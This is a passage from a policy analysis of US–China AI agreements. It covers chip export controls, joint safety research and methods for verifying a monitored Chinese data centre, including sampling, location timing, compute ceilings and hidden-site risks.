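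The more recent *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) is less specific about chip sales to China. It assumes that NATO's members and China have signed a limit on frontier AI, and studies the conditions for raising it. China would care about these conditions because a fixed limit with no agreed end could keep it behind.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for AI agreements. Seven include a registry of where chips are, but only three include export controls on AI chips. This suggests that in most of the proposals, knowing where chips are takes priority over denying them to particular countries. A registry could operate with or without an embargo, but an embargo would make honest declarations harder, because a Chinese company that registered smuggled chips would give Washington evidence against itself and its supplier. Washington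 and Beijing would probably need an amnesty for chips already in China, which the American officials who enforce the controls would dislike.

### Joint research and shared computing

MacCarthy and Schonander propose regular meetings where government experts would share ways to test models and reduce risks, without trading concessions. Such general advice should need few export licences. Singer wants American companies to help prepare the exchanges so that officials do not accidentally reveal trade secrets.

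Joint work on the most capable models would be much harder. In June 2026 the US government ordered the American AI developer Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the company could not sort users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to Fable resumed on 1 July, but two weeks later the government still restricted Mythos 5 to approved American users.

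A Chinese researcher would therefore have needed a licence to help test Mythos, even for purely defensive purposes. Anthropic's chief executive had already refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. The industry analyst Paul Triolo, whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, calls Chinese access to the latest American models "politically radioactive".

Sharing computing power might be easier on a small scale. A joint laboratory with 500 H200 chips in another country would have about 7.9 million units of processing performance, below the 12-million threshold in Washington's November rule on remote access. That is enough for a good deal of safety research, though other export rules might still apply. A larger cluster would probably need a licence, and officials would worry about how it was used. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product,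 so the two sides could not cleanly separate safety work from work that strengthens a competitor.

### Monitored chips in a Chinese data centre

Suppose both governments accept the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ calculations, and a Chinese company wants 10,000 H200s for a monitored data centre. The company would use the chips to run existing models, not to train prohibited ones.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would decide whether to license chip sales. A January 2026 rule lets it approve H200 sales to China case by case. But Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) objects to two of the conditions: the US government takes a share of the revenue, and the chips must pass through the United States for testing. The testing has increased Chinese fears that someone could tamper with the chips. China would also have to let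 the chips in, and its customs officers have already blocked H200s. A joint test before delivery, followed by seals from both governments, might ease each side's suspicions better than a test by the United States alone.

**Inspectors.** Export controls assume that officials can check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the controls give them no way to do so. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe methods that BIS, exporters or private auditors could use within about a year. They suggest that the same methods could later help monitor an AI agreement.

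Beijing is unlikely to let BIS inspect Chinese data centres on its own. Joint teams would be more acceptable, and China would presumably want its own inspectors in American data centres. Those visits might need export licences, because US law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export.

Inspectors could look for missing chips by checking a random sample of the 10,000. If the company had secretly moved 5 per cent of them elsewhere, the chance that a sample of *n* chips would include none of the missing ones is about 0.95ⁿ. With 59 chips this is about 0.05, so the inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of discovering the diversion. If only 1 per cent were missing, they would need to check about 300 for the same chance.

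Inspectors would have to check that the chips were real. American prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers as part of a smuggling scheme. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing that equipment works, and note that a secret key stored inside a chip can be used to verify its identity when it is powered on.

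Between visits, a trusted server could check each chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip can be at most 200 kilometres away. Engineers have tried a simple version with H100s. The method costs little, but whoever controlled the servers could falsify the results, so the two governments would have to agree on who ran the servers inside China.

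With countries such as Malaysia and Singapore in mind, Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. In China this would revive the fear of tampering, because American officials would hold the chips unobserved before returning them. It would be better to send the chips to a jointly run office.

**Checking the work.** An H200 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second on 8-bit numbers. If training used half of that capacity, the whole data centre would reach the treaty's ceiling in:

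10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 101,000 seconds, or 28 hours.

The draft treaty requires continuous checks, which could include cameras, resident inspectors, and measurements of electricity use and network traffic. Monthly visits like those COCOM attached to computer sales would be useless. Training usually needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow network cables would make prohibited training difficult.

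Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work on their own machine and compare the results. Rerunning one-thousandth of the work in real time would take about ten H200s. An export exception for that machine would be small and easy to supervise. If the data centre used Huawei chips, the United States would not have to license the main hardware, but they might lack the security features that remote checks depend on. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether outside measurements could fully replace those features.

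**What each side could learn.** American inspectors would learn the data centre's size, how heavily the company used it and perhaps which models it ran. They would learn much more if the company applied to train a model using more than 10²² calculations, because the draft requires it to disclose all the training code and data. China would learn how the monitoring worked, which could help its engineers evade it. Its inspectors in the United States might also see newer chips and network designs.

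Hendrycks and colleagues suggest letting an AI system inspect the code on site and report only whether the company had kept the rules. This could protect secrets from human inspectors, but each government would need to be sure that the other had not hidden something in the system. They describe the idea as speculative.

The draft also mentions a remote switch that would let the Executive Council disable chips. China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about this kind of feature. China could in principle veto the switch's use, since the council decides by consensus, but the veto would protect China only if the switch needed a Chinese key as well as an American one.

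**Inspectors could miss secret data centres.** Monitoring this data centre well would reveal nothing about a hidden one. Avellar and Grunewald write that IAEA inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme partly because they concentrated on declared facilities. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden site with 5,000 H100s could pass the treaty's ceiling in about 56 hours. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that clusters of fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult to find, and they rely on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers as well as satellites.

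Monitoring the data centre therefore looks feasible, at least when the operator is a company that cannot secretly build another, but it gives much less assurance against a government willing to hide chips.

### Keep the controls out of the talks

MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls, open models and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. Both countries have reason to fear cyberattacks and biological weapons, so neither should need concessions to discuss how to prevent them. They quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants tighter controls to preserve the largest possible American lead. He argues that tighter controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". Unlike MacCarthy and Schonander, he also hopes for an agreement that limits AI development in both countries.

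Singer rejects any deal that trades chips for safety commitments. He notes that at the 2024 Geneva talks, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted to lift the chip controls. Keeping safety talks separate from the controls would let the experts work without reopening that dispute.

The main objection to pursuing AI agreements alongside chip controls is that China does not consider the two separate. Fudan University calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in talks on AI. But Beijing has attended talks while the controls were in force, so the objection is not decisive against an incident channel or an exchange of testing methods. It is much stronger against a treaty that involves monitoring chips, because the negotiators would have to decide who could buy them.

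### Use the controls as leverage

Bessent has come closest to this position among senior American officials. According to Fudan University, he argued that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that this lead was why China wanted to discuss guardrails. He did not offer to exchange chips for Chinese restraint. But if the lead is why China is willing to negotiate, the controls that help protect that lead give Washington bargaining power. Washington could relax the controls in stages as China met its commitments, and restore them if China stopped complying.

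This works only if China wants what the United States is prepared to sell. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) says chip controls were absent from the May summit partly because Beijing feels less urgency to win relief as its own industry grows. Fudan University reports that Chinese companies supplied more than 41 per cent of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025. China's refusal to buy many H200s also suggests that it is less eager for relief. It might want newer chips much more, but those are the ones Congress is least willing to let it buy.

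Bargaining with the controls could also weaken them. Chung argues in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race* that allies will be less willing to cooperate if they expect Washington to trade the controls away, and that companies will keep their Chinese business ready for the next time they are relaxed. He wants a new COCOM, whose members would have to trust that the United States was not using their restrictions to get a better trade deal. Chatham House likewise says that Washington's policy changes have made it hard for supplier countries such as the Netherlands and Japan to plan.

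### Relax the controls in return for Chinese sponsorship

According to Singer, China's delegation in Geneva sought looser controls, and Fudan University wants gradual negotiations that would respect Chinese companies' "legitimate procurement needs". Neither made a detailed offer to sponsor an AI regime in return. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes closer to such an offer, because it would give China normal access to chips once China accepted its limits and inspections.

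The best argument for this exchange is that a demanding regime would require China to give up more than the Soviet Union did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. More chips would also give Chinese companies less reason to publish their models' weights. And chips bought legally for a monitored data centre would be easier to watch than smuggled ones.

But if China left the agreement, the United States could not easily take the chips back. The United States would have given China several years of computing power in return for promises that Beijing could abandon in a day. Selling only a few chips at a time would reduce this risk, as would the draft's tighter rule on chipmaking equipment.

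Leasing would reduce it further. Chung proposes that American cloud companies rent computing power to Chinese customers instead of selling them chips, so that Washington could cut off access in a crisis. He proposes this as a way to compete with China, but it could also be offered in exchange for an AI agreement. Washington's ability to cut off access would make the offer unattractive to Beijing, however. Fudan University doubts that China will build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies it considers unstable or beyond its control.
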